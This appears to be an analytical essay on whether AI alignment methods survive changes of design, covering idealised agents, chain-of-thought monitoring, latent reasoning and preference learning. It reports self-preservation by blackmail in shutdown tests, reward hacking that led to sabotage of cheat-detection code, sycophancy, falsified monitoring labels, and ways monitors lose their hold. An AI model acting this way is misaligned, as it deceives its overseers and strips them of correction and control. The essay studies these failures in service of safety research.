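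For real software, Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that every change a program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that people can still establish facts about the program as it changes. The Löbian obstacle limits what the program can establish about its own rule for accepting changes, but it does not stop people who check the program from outside, because they can use a stronger theory than the program does.

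I don't think this is strong evidence for interstice's claim, because the obstacle rules out only one simple method and there has been real progress on alternatives. But nobody has yet shown how a realistic agent could preserve its goal through an unlimited series of smarter successors, even when the goal is an explicit formula.

### An agent with no use for power

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an agent that maximises reward, but they arrange its situation so that power over the outside world would not help it get reward.

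The agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The interaction is divided into episodes, and the agent tries to maximise reward only within the current one. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, with zero reward for any remaining steps. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then all the rewards it is trying to maximise are fixed.

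The agent still has to learn how its world works, and it might learn the wrong thing. It could conclude that what counts is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the reward the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does. An agent that believed it would have a reason to trick the operator into having somebody change the number later.

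Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising memory use. A world-model that needs *ℓ* cells of memory to work out what happens during an episode gets a starting weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take more memory, so with a small enough *β* the agent should favour models in which the outside world stands still until the episode ends.

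They prove two main results, one about ability and one about safety. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions so that the agent can learn from them. The ability result is that the probability of this falls to zero over time, and the agent's expected reward per episode eventually becomes at least about as high as the mentor's. The safety result is that, as *β* approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a "benign" model, one in which its rewards don't depend on outside events that it caused during the episode.

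Both results assume that the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting are among the possibilities the agent considers, that no information leaves the room while the door is shut, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The first assumption in effect requires the agent to simulate the entire world, along with many alternatives. The safety result also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. Cohen and colleagues support this by showing that among the better programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory, but this is fairly indirect evidence for a claim about models of the whole world.

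The theorem is also only asymptotic. It gives no date by which the agent becomes unambitious, and for the period before that Cohen and colleagues have only informal arguments. They expect the agent to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

Still, this is a rare example of a safety result that doesn't depend on the agent being weak. Cohen and colleagues argue that it would hold even if the agent became omniscient. But being unambitious doesn't make BoMAI fully aligned. It is designed to maximise reward, so like Christiano's party planner it has an incentive to give answers that merely look good to the operator. It also has to stay in its room, so a competitor that let a similar agent act freely in the world could do many things with it that BoMAI's owners could not. This lost usefulness is an alignment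 tax.

### Choosing a goal and keeping its meaning

Even with a perfect agent, someone has to specify *U*. Hibbard's example goal, "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", already requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health. Human values in general are much harder to specify. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a mathematical utility function cannot capture them, because evolution produced many separate ways of telling good from bad, at different times and for different contexts.

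This seems too strong logically, because *U* can take the agent's whole history as input and so depend on context as much as we like. It is more convincing in practice, since nobody knows how to write such a function down. The problem is also less severe for some of the agents interstice has in mind, such as one whose goal is to make paperclips, because that goal is much shorter to specify.

Even a correctly written goal can lose its meaning when the agent's model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. Its utility function now refers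 to things that, as far as the agent can tell, don't exist.

de Blanc proposed translating the goal automatically. Given an old model and a new one, the method looks for a way to map the states of each onto the states of the other, so that either model can stand in for the other as closely as possible when predicting what actions do and what the agent will see. The agent then scores a state of the new model by translating it into the old one and applying the original utility function.

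De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search matched the ends of the two corridors and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wanted to be at the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect. But de Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and needs too much computation for large ones.

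This undermines the neat separation between the goal and everything else. If *U* is about the agent's observations, it survives any change of model, because the possible observations stay the same, but it specifies the wrong goal and makes the delusion box attractive. Defining *U* over the world fixes that, but a better model can then break the definition. With a reliable, automatic translator, people would only have to solve this problem once. Without one, somebody has to restate the goal after each big change in how the agent understands the world, which is the kind of recurring work interstice describes.

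The last problem is computing power. In his 2000 paper, Hutter also described a version of AIXI that a computer could run, which does better than any other agent limited to time *t* and length *l*. Its running time is of the order of *t* × 2^*l*, so each extra bit of length doubles the work. At 100 bits, 2^*l* is already about 10³⁰. Cohen and colleagues call their own agent "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, the textbook rule for perfect play in games like chess, which was known long before programs could play chess well. They hope the same safety features can later be added to practical systems. Adding them is harder if those systems are neural networks, which have no separate term for the goal.

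## Neural networks, whose goals have to be trained in

A designer can replace an idealised agent's predictor without changing its goal. Neural networks don't allow this, because the same weights hold whatever knowledge and goals the network has. interstice's *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* illustrates the problem with a short fable about an AI that wants to upgrade itself.

The AI began as a very large transformer, and training gave it, more or less by accident, a goal that paperclips satisfy best. It has copied itself to a remote server and rented an accelerator chip. The chip could run the AI much faster if its network were sparse in the right way, with many connections that the chip could skip because they are missing or have a weight of zero. To get that speed, the AI has to build a successor that has a different network but still pursues paperclips.

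Automatic techniques can convert the weights to the sparse form, usually without much loss of performance. The AI can also train the successor a bit more, with extra reward for paperclips. When it examines the new network with interpretability tools, it finds what seems to be a cluster of neurons that represents paperclips and raises the value the network assigns to a situation. It then looks for help in formal methods and finds papers on the Löbian obstacle.

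Good performance shows that the successor is still capable, but not what goals it will pursue. Extra reward for paperclips might produce a system that wants the reward rather than the paperclips. The cluster of neurons is a good sign, but the AI's grasp of the structure is "a bit fuzzy". interstice concludes that the AI's ability to copy itself makes its problem easier than the one people face, but far from trivial.

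interstice doesn't spell out the argument behind the fable, but it seems to have three premises:

1. Every alignment method for neural networks relies on particular features of a design.
2. Competitive designs keep changing those features.
3. No feature is both common to all competitive designs and enough to align them.

If all three premises are true, every method eventually stops working and people have to find another. Premise 2 makes this search recur, because if designs stopped changing, people could find a method for the last one and be done. Premise 3 rules out any method that relies only on something that never changes.

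### What each method takes for granted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback only helps if the people giving the feedback can tell which outputs are better. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* treats this limitation as the central problem, since people won't be able to reliably supervise models much more capable than they are.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, points out a second assumption, that the model has already learned many behaviours from text. Human feedback mostly selects among them. Byrnes illustrates this with made-up probabilities of a model correctly answering a hard mathematical problem: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 per cent after pre-training, 1 per cent after human feedback, and 30 per cent after training on problems with checkable answers. On these figures, pre-training multiplies the probability by about 10⁴⁷,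 and all later training multiplies it by about 300. Developers also add a penalty to stop human feedback from moving the model too far from its pre-trained state. A system that had to learn everything from reward would have no human behaviours to select from, so such light training would teach it very little.

Training on documents about good values depends even more directly on pre-training. When a language model learns that the next letter in some text is "a", it also becomes disposed to write "a" there. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says people don't learn this way. Someone who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. By the same reasoning, a system that doesn't imitate what it reads could study a description of a kind and honest AI and learn what its developers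 hoped for without becoming kind or honest itself.

Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from most of the leading AI companies, explains why this works. While a transformer produces a single token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as text, which it then reads when producing the next token. A chain of reasoning with more steps than the network has layers therefore has to pass through the text at some point. People can usually understand the text because pre-training gives models a strong habit of using words as people do.

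So the method relies on both a limit of the architecture and a habit. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could remove the limit by adopting designs that reason in "latent" form, passing themselves lists of numbers instead of words. Heavy reinforcement learning could weaken the habit. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) acknowledges this dependence and makes it a condition that the most advanced AI systems "keep looking like LLMs" (large language models).

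The remaining methods look at a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something in these numbers, such as whether the model is lying. A feature dictionary breaks the activations down into a long list of directions, each ideally standing for one concept. Both methods assume that the network represents what people are looking for in a simple form, such as a direction, at a known place. Even two networks with the same architecture usually arrange their activations differently, so a probe trained on one is normally useless on the other.

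These tools also work poorly on current designs. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites a December 2025 post in which interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind judged that most available tools handle poorly the behaviours that now matter most, which are those of large models that act as agents in complicated environments and reason at length.

### Methods that ignore the design

Some methods work without examining the system's internals. Developers can rate any system's outputs and watch how any agent behaves in a test scenario, whatever its architecture. These methods seem to be a counterexample to premise 1.

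Two systems can behave identically in training and still have different goals. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano says that penalising bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward and try harder to avoid detection. Whether this happens depends on how the system generalises from its training, which developers can control only crudely.

Byrnes illustrates this with hypothetical numbers for a model's behaviour after pre-training: 38 per cent is nice and stays nice, 2 per cent is nice only until an opportunity for treachery arises, and 60 per cent is rude or incoherent. Ratings can remove the last group but can't separate the first two. If those two grow in proportion, the result is 95 per cent genuinely nice and 5 per cent treacherous. If pre-training had instead left 2 per cent genuinely nice and 38 per cent treacherous, the same ratings would have produced a system that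 was 95 per cent treacherous.

Byrnes thinks current language models start with a good ratio because people who write nice things on the internet are mostly not plotting anything. If that's right, a method that uses only behaviour can be applied to any design, but whether it works still depends on the design, though this dependence is harder to see.

Methods that do look inside give better evidence against premise 1. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared small language models that wrote out their reasoning with others that reasoned in latent form. They gave the models questions in mathematics and common sense, with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted a model as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted one. A monitor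 then had to detect this from only the run with the hint.

Probes on the model's activations at the answer performed well most consistently, whether the reasoning was written or latent. Monitors that read the written reasoning did as well in mathematics, where an answer taken from a hint often didn't match the working, but the reasoning gave less evidence in the common-sense questions. How well a monitor did depended more on the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals than on the form of the reasoning.

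So training a probe worked for both kinds of model, even though each network had its own probe. A procedure that needs no new research counts as a general method, however often people have to repeat it. But these models had about a billion parameters, and the latent ones had learned from versions that wrote out their reasoning, so the two kinds may have had more in common than two separately developed designs would.

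The procedure also needs labelled examples. Ferreira and colleagues could get these by asking every question twice, but nobody has a similar way to find out whether a system much smarter than its developers is waiting for a chance to betray them. Premise 1 seems roughly right about the methods people would most like to rely on, but too strong as a claim about all methods.

### How much will competitive designs change?

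In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used "recurrent depth". Such a model, also called a looped transformer, runs information through the same block of layers several times (Reece 2026, *Astra*), so it can do more reasoning before it has to write anything down. According to Hashim (2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*), this is commercially attractive because developers can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

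Premise 2 predicts this, and several safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt said it might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if true. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that the model still has to write down much of its reasoning. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that Pachocki said OpenAI was committed to keeping that reasoning interpretable.

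OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's documentation that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but it isn't clear that the loops caused this. The AI writer Sebastian Raschka, in an essay translated in Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026), argued that better models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need less written reasoning whatever their architecture.

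Pachocki also thought that monitoring was becoming more fragile for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found some of those reasons. Models better at predicting text can do more without writing their reasoning down, and reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. Some architecture changes also improved unwritten reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) draws a similar conclusion about text prediction from evidence on several models.

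This is a problem for monitoring, because developers are very unlikely to stop improving text prediction. A method can therefore lose the feature it relies on even if the architecture stays the same, but developers may be able to restore it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its eventual output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. Developers can therefore control some changes in design, although Premise 2 treats such changes as outside alignment researchers' control.

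Experts disagree a lot about how big the coming changes will be. In 2016, before transformers existed, Christiano guessed that powerful AI might consist of a large neural network with memory and attention, trained by some kind of reinforcement learning. Christiano thinks this is a good description of AI in 2026, and suspects that the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI will, if anything, be smaller than those of the last ten years. Even so, they could be large, because the last ten years included the transformer, chatbots trained on human feedback, and models that reason at length.

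Christiano also gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that people could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. One reader objected that no current technique has a real chance of scaling that far, since most amount to reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour. Christiano counts this kind of training among the existing methods and is more confident in it than the reader is.

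The 20 to 30 per cent is not the probability of premise 2, because the breakdown that worries Christiano doesn't require a new design. A model that hacks into another company to get reward could become one that tries to take over a government just by getting smarter. The estimate also stops at broadly superhuman AI, and interstice is mostly concerned with what happens after that, so the other 70 to 80 per cent is not the probability that interstice is wrong.

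Byrnes predicts a shift to AI that uses the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. This shift would be "much bigger" than the one that changed the field when language models moved to transformers from recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carried a running summary. A brain-like system would learn a model of the world and an estimate of how good any situation is, and choose plans that score well. All its motives would ultimately come from a reward function, and it would never stop learning.

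Most of the methods above would then simultaneously lose what they rely on. The system would not imitate text, so human feedback and documents about values would have no such imitation to build on. Its weights would keep changing, so passing an audit in January would be weak evidence about the system in June. Supervision by a weaker but trusted AI would also get harder. If the stronger system had spent six months planning a company, the supervisor could hardly judge one of its decisions without learning everything the system had learned in that time.

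The main evidence for Byrnes's prediction is the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the cortex is a fairly uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify, and that nobody yet knows how it works. That is a good reason to think other powerful designs exist, but it doesn't show that one of them will overtake language models. Byrnes believes language models will never reach superintelligence, but says the post won't argue for this. Language models have become much more capable since Byrnes wrote the post, without a change of paradigm.

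Other researchers are also pursuing new designs. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the work of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, on systems that predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of the exact words or pixels.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander estimates how soon a new paradigm might arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted so far. If a paradigm is *T* years old, the rule gives it a probability of *T*/(*T* + *t*) of surviving another *t* years, so there is a 25 per cent chance that it ends within *T*/3 years. That is three years for transformers, which are nine years old, and a little over five for modern deep learning, which is about sixteen.

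This guess is based only on the dates, so it shouldn't carry much weight. Alexander's other, more useful point is that the leading companies have little reason to risk a new design while making language models bigger still works, and will switch when it stops working. Premise 2 therefore looks likely over decades, but much less certain over the few years in which AI might become superhuman.

interstice's own fable involves a much smaller change than any of these. The AI needs a sparser version of the network it already has, and it can run both versions on the same inputs and compare them. The smaller the change, the more believable it is that competition will keep forcing it, but also the more likely it is that the old methods will still work. To support interstice's conclusion, there have to be many changes that are large enough to break alignment methods and still worth making.

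### Is there anything that all designs share?

A method could keep working through any number of new designs if it relied on something that every capable network ends up with, perhaps a shared set of concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's "natural abstraction" hypothesis is that the world favours certain ways of summarising it, so very different learners will tend to settle on the same ones. If so, a successor's concept of a paperclip might be easy to find, because it would relate to other concepts in much the same way as its predecessor's did.

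There is some evidence that different networks learn similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) compared networks by checking whether they placed the same items close together. Better language models were more similar to vision models, even though the two had learned from different kinds of data. But the similarity was low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the paper left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

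Rishi Jha and colleagues went further in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), which presents a way to translate embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent text, from one network to another. The method learns to do this without examples of the same text in both networks, even when their architectures and training data differ. This could hardly work unless the networks arranged meanings in a similar way. De Blanc wanted an automatic translator between an idealised agent's old model of the world and its new one, and this method is a practical version of that.

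All these networks learned from data that people produced or selected, so the results may not extend to an AI that learns mostly from its own experience. Two minds can also share concepts without sharing goals. Byrnes points out that hunters use their understanding of what an animal wants to kill it, and a hunter and a conservationist can have the same concept of a deer but different goals for it. The AI in the fable could find a perfect match for "paperclip" in its successor and still not know whether the successor wants paperclips.

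So convergence weakens premise 3 without refuting it. Convergence would help people or an AI refer to the same thing in different networks, but they would still need a way to tell what each network's goals are. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, bases its work on the hope that networks have a different feature in common, which is that everything a network computes has an explanation that an algorithm can find.

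Byrnes's view strongly supports premise 2 but helps interstice less here. In a brain-like AI, programmers would write the reward function themselves. Byrnes thinks the part of the human reward function behind compassion and respect for norms might amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of code, though nobody knows what they are. Byrnes also expects that basically one such design could do every kind of work, as the human brain does. If that is right, people face one very hard alignment problem after the next paradigm shift, not necessarily an endless series of them. The series would continue only if the systems kept redesigning themselves.

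### Why not just avoid messy models?

The commenter who told interstice that people could simply not build messy models reasoned that people only have to make things go well, and don't have to align one particular design or even write down their goals in one particular way. The commenter found it "hugely implausible" that every way of making things go well would be too hard.

interstice's reply, that sticking to cleaner designs is itself a tax, leaves open how large the tax is. That depends on the models and on the competition. If a looped transformer gives the same performance for less money, a company that refuses to use one in order to keep its model's reasoning readable pays the difference. An extra round of training to restore readable reasoning also costs something, but perhaps a good deal less.

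Another commenter disputed the reply's assumption that messier systems perform better. They argued that sparsity makes networks faster and should also make them easier to verify, and that separating a model's concepts more cleanly should improve both the model and people's understanding of it. Competition would then push designers towards systems that are easier to align, and the alignment tax might even be negative. interstice thought that sparser models might well be easier to verify, but that this was hardly inevitable, and that the improvement might not be large enough to bring the alignment tax close to zero.

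This seems the right thing to disagree about. The first commenter is surely right that people can choose among designs, but interstice's argument only requires that the most competitive design remain somewhat messier than the most alignable one. The evidence from written reasoning is mixed. Writing out their reasoning originally made models both more capable and easier to monitor, so developers got the safety benefit without giving anything up. Now that models can do more without writing anything down, developers may have to give something up to keep that benefit.

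## Have methods carried over from one design to the next?

Learning from human preferences has one of the longest records among the alignment methods that companies use today. Five years before ChatGPT appeared, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues used it to train agents that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017).

A person watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. If it gives the two clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, its predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is:

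*e*^(*R*₁) / (*e*^(*R*₁) + *e*^(*R*₂))

The predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is 50 per cent when the two clips have equal total predicted reward, and about 73 per cent when clip 1's total is higher by 1. The agent then trained to maximise predicted reward while the person kept comparing new clips. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips without anyone having written a reward function for them.

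That robot had never read any text, so human feedback can evidently teach a simple skill from nothing, though this doesn't show that it could teach honesty that way. Byrnes may still be right that human feedback on a language model mostly selects among behaviours the model has already learned.

The formula carried over to language models, but researchers had to add something at almost every step. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and added the penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model. The robots had not needed this penalty because they had no pre-trained model. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the model's writing style. With 60,000 comparisons of summaries, the model mostly learned to copy sentences from the article, apparently because the people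 judging the summaries relied on simple rules of thumb.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained the model on human demonstrations before collecting comparisons, and mixed in ordinary text to recover some of the ability lost in preference training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgements about harmfulness with those of an AI model that followed a list of written principles. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic still used a preference model, its name for this kind of reward model, when it trained Claude 4 in 2025.

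One could count preference learning as a single method that has lasted nine years, or as a series of methods with a common core. It doesn't meet Christiano's own standard for a scalable method, since each addition was a small discovery, but the additions seem to have taken few resources compared with the models they went into.

The method's main weakness has carried over too. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that all five AI assistants it tested told users what they wanted to hear, and that both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. The robot and the assistants have almost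 nothing in common as designs, but people trained both using judgments of how good their behavior looked.

### From chatbots to agents

The best-documented case of a method failing to carry over came when chatbots became agents. Until Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training used ordinary conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues say that this was enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for models that read email and took actions by themselves.

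The failure showed up in a fictional test where the model works for a company, reads the company's email, and finds out that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) ran this test on models from several developers for *Agentic Misalignment*, and both Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of trials. The companies' models were different, but similar training had left the same kind of gap in them.

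Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic's alignment training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, some other part of the training might have generalised badly, or the training might never have covered this sort of situation. They mostly favoured the third, in which the model fell back on what it had absorbed from pre-training, including many science fiction stories about treacherous AI. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had stopped playing the character Anthropic had trained.

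They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved on average across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
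| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The last result is surprising. The AI in those examples only gives advice, has no tools and is in no danger of being shut down, yet training on them improved behaviour as much as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

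This is fairly good evidence that a method can carry over to situations its designers did not have in mind, but also that small details matter. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no extra training. When they used the existing preference model to pick the good examples, the results were worse than with a simple filter, probably because that model was poor at judging how an agent should behave. The preference model had generalised from chat to agents no better than Claude had.

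Kutasov and colleagues intervened earlier in training. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. To see whether such gains last, they put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning, three of which had first been trained on the documents. Those three stayed ahead of the fourth. But the reinforcement learning used tasks that target harmlessness, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents.

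Training on programming tasks may have the opposite effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real ones, where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the code 12 per cent of the time.

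They then gave this model standard preference training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as an agent, so anyone who tested it only in chat would have missed the problem. More varied safety training helped. It also helped to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it mostly didn't pick up the other bad behaviour.

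Teaching models to reason at length has had a milder effect of the same kind. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that it made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Another round of safety training restored the refusals but reduced the models' ability to reason. The old method still worked in that case, but developers had to apply it again after the reasoning training.

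Jack Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, is gloomier in *Interpretability team priorities update* than Kutasov and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets, most of which did worse than the advice, and reported what set the best ones apart. Someone who picks a dataset without that search would probably see the poor generalization Lindsey describes.

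New failures have also kept appearing. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Kutasov and colleagues describe their now-standard process for handling such problems: guess the cause, test the guess, look for a fix that also helps in situations unlike the training data, and apply it to the next large model. Researchers can reuse this process on each new model but have to find the fixes again, which is close to what interstice means by recurring work.

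Some of the work of tracing bad traits to their causes might become routine. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a given trait more common, and Apollo's researchers have checked it on several training set-ups. If it also works on future set-ups, developers could use measurements to find the source of a bad trait, which they now have to guess, but they would still have to remove it.

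### Larger models and other families

Alignment methods seem to carry over more easily to larger models than to new designs. Canale's measurements on Qwen models suggested that some alignment problems grow more slowly than the models do. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, and has seen improvements. But Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, so they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the best method AI agents found for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, though Anthropic notes that nobody checked whether such gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

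Models can also pass their behaviour on directly, because developers often train a new model on example answers written by an existing one. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwelcome traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had learned only from such examples. It expressed negative emotions, was confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in the test described above.

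The obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show the trait, but this works surprisingly badly. By comparing Gemini's training with that of Olmo, an open model, Engels and Nanda traced the blackmail and the confusion about dates largely to the teacher. For each of these traits they found a small set of prompts that mattered. Deleting the prompts did not remove the trait, but having a different teacher answer them did. (The negative emotions depended less on the teacher.)

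So a developer who has aligned one model well may be able to use it as a teacher and get some of the next model's alignment with little extra work. Engels and Nanda conclude roughly this, that a behaviour is easier to transfer once a teacher has it. Bad behaviour transfers the same way, and nobody yet knows which features of the examples transmit it.

One way that models pass on traits does seem to depend on the design. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned animals. A second model trained on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. A developer who switches to a new base model therefore can't rely on this effect to pass on the old model's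 traits, but is also less likely to pass on its hidden faults.

All of this assumes that the new model learns by imitating text, which Byrnes's brain-like AI would not do.

### Other architectures

Developers have already changed architectures once on a large scale, by adopting mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can be very large without using all its weights on every token. Preference training works on these models, but developers had to fix a problem with reinforcement learning, which they use for preference training and other purposes.

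The model writes a batch of answers, and the training algorithm then updates the weights several times. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly outdated model. Many algorithms correct for this by comparing how probable each token is under the new weights and the old ones. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that in one of Alibaba's mixture-of-experts models, about 10 per cent of the experts that handled a given answer changed after every update. This made the token probabilities fluctuate, and training could collapse. They first dealt with this by forcing the new model to use the same experts as the old one. They later compared the probability of the whole answer instead, which is much steadier.

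Diffusion language models needed a bigger repair. These models start from a text with all its words masked and fill them in over several passes, in any order, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. The difference matters for direct preference optimisation, a popular form of preference training that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. It does without a separate reward model and scores an answer *y* by how much more probable training has made it:

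*s*(*y*) = *β* log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a copy from before training, and β sets how strongly the method keeps π close to π₀. Training raises the score of the answer people preferred relative to the score of the one they rejected.

An ordinary language model can calculate π(*y*) exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, but a diffusion model can only estimate a lower bound on it, by masking words at random and measuring how well it fills them in. The estimates are noisy, and the score depends on the difference between two of them. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) reduced the noise by taking more samples and by masking the same words for both models, so some of the errors cancel. Preference training then improved the model's score by 4.7 percentage points on a school mathematics test and 4.0 on an instruction-following test.

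Those tests measure usefulness and provide little evidence about what the model would do with an opportunity to cheat. Still, the repairs for both architectures are encouraging. In each case the method relied on a feature of the old design, as interstice's argument predicts, but researchers could identify the missing feature and find a substitute while keeping the method.

Methods that look inside networks have also worked on new architectures. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied three techniques developed for transformers to two recurrent networks, Mamba and RWKV. One technique changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Another shows what the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. The third uses probes to recover the right answer from a model that has learned to give wrong answers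 in certain contexts, which is a small-scale version of detecting lies. The techniques mostly worked, and the researchers could also intervene on the running summary that a recurrent network keeps.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used feature dictionaries to compare a transformer with a Mamba model. They found that most features in one had a close match in the other. Both models also had similar machinery for continuing a repeated pattern, but Mamba stored information about each token one position later, so a researcher who looked for it in exactly the same place as in the transformer would have missed it.

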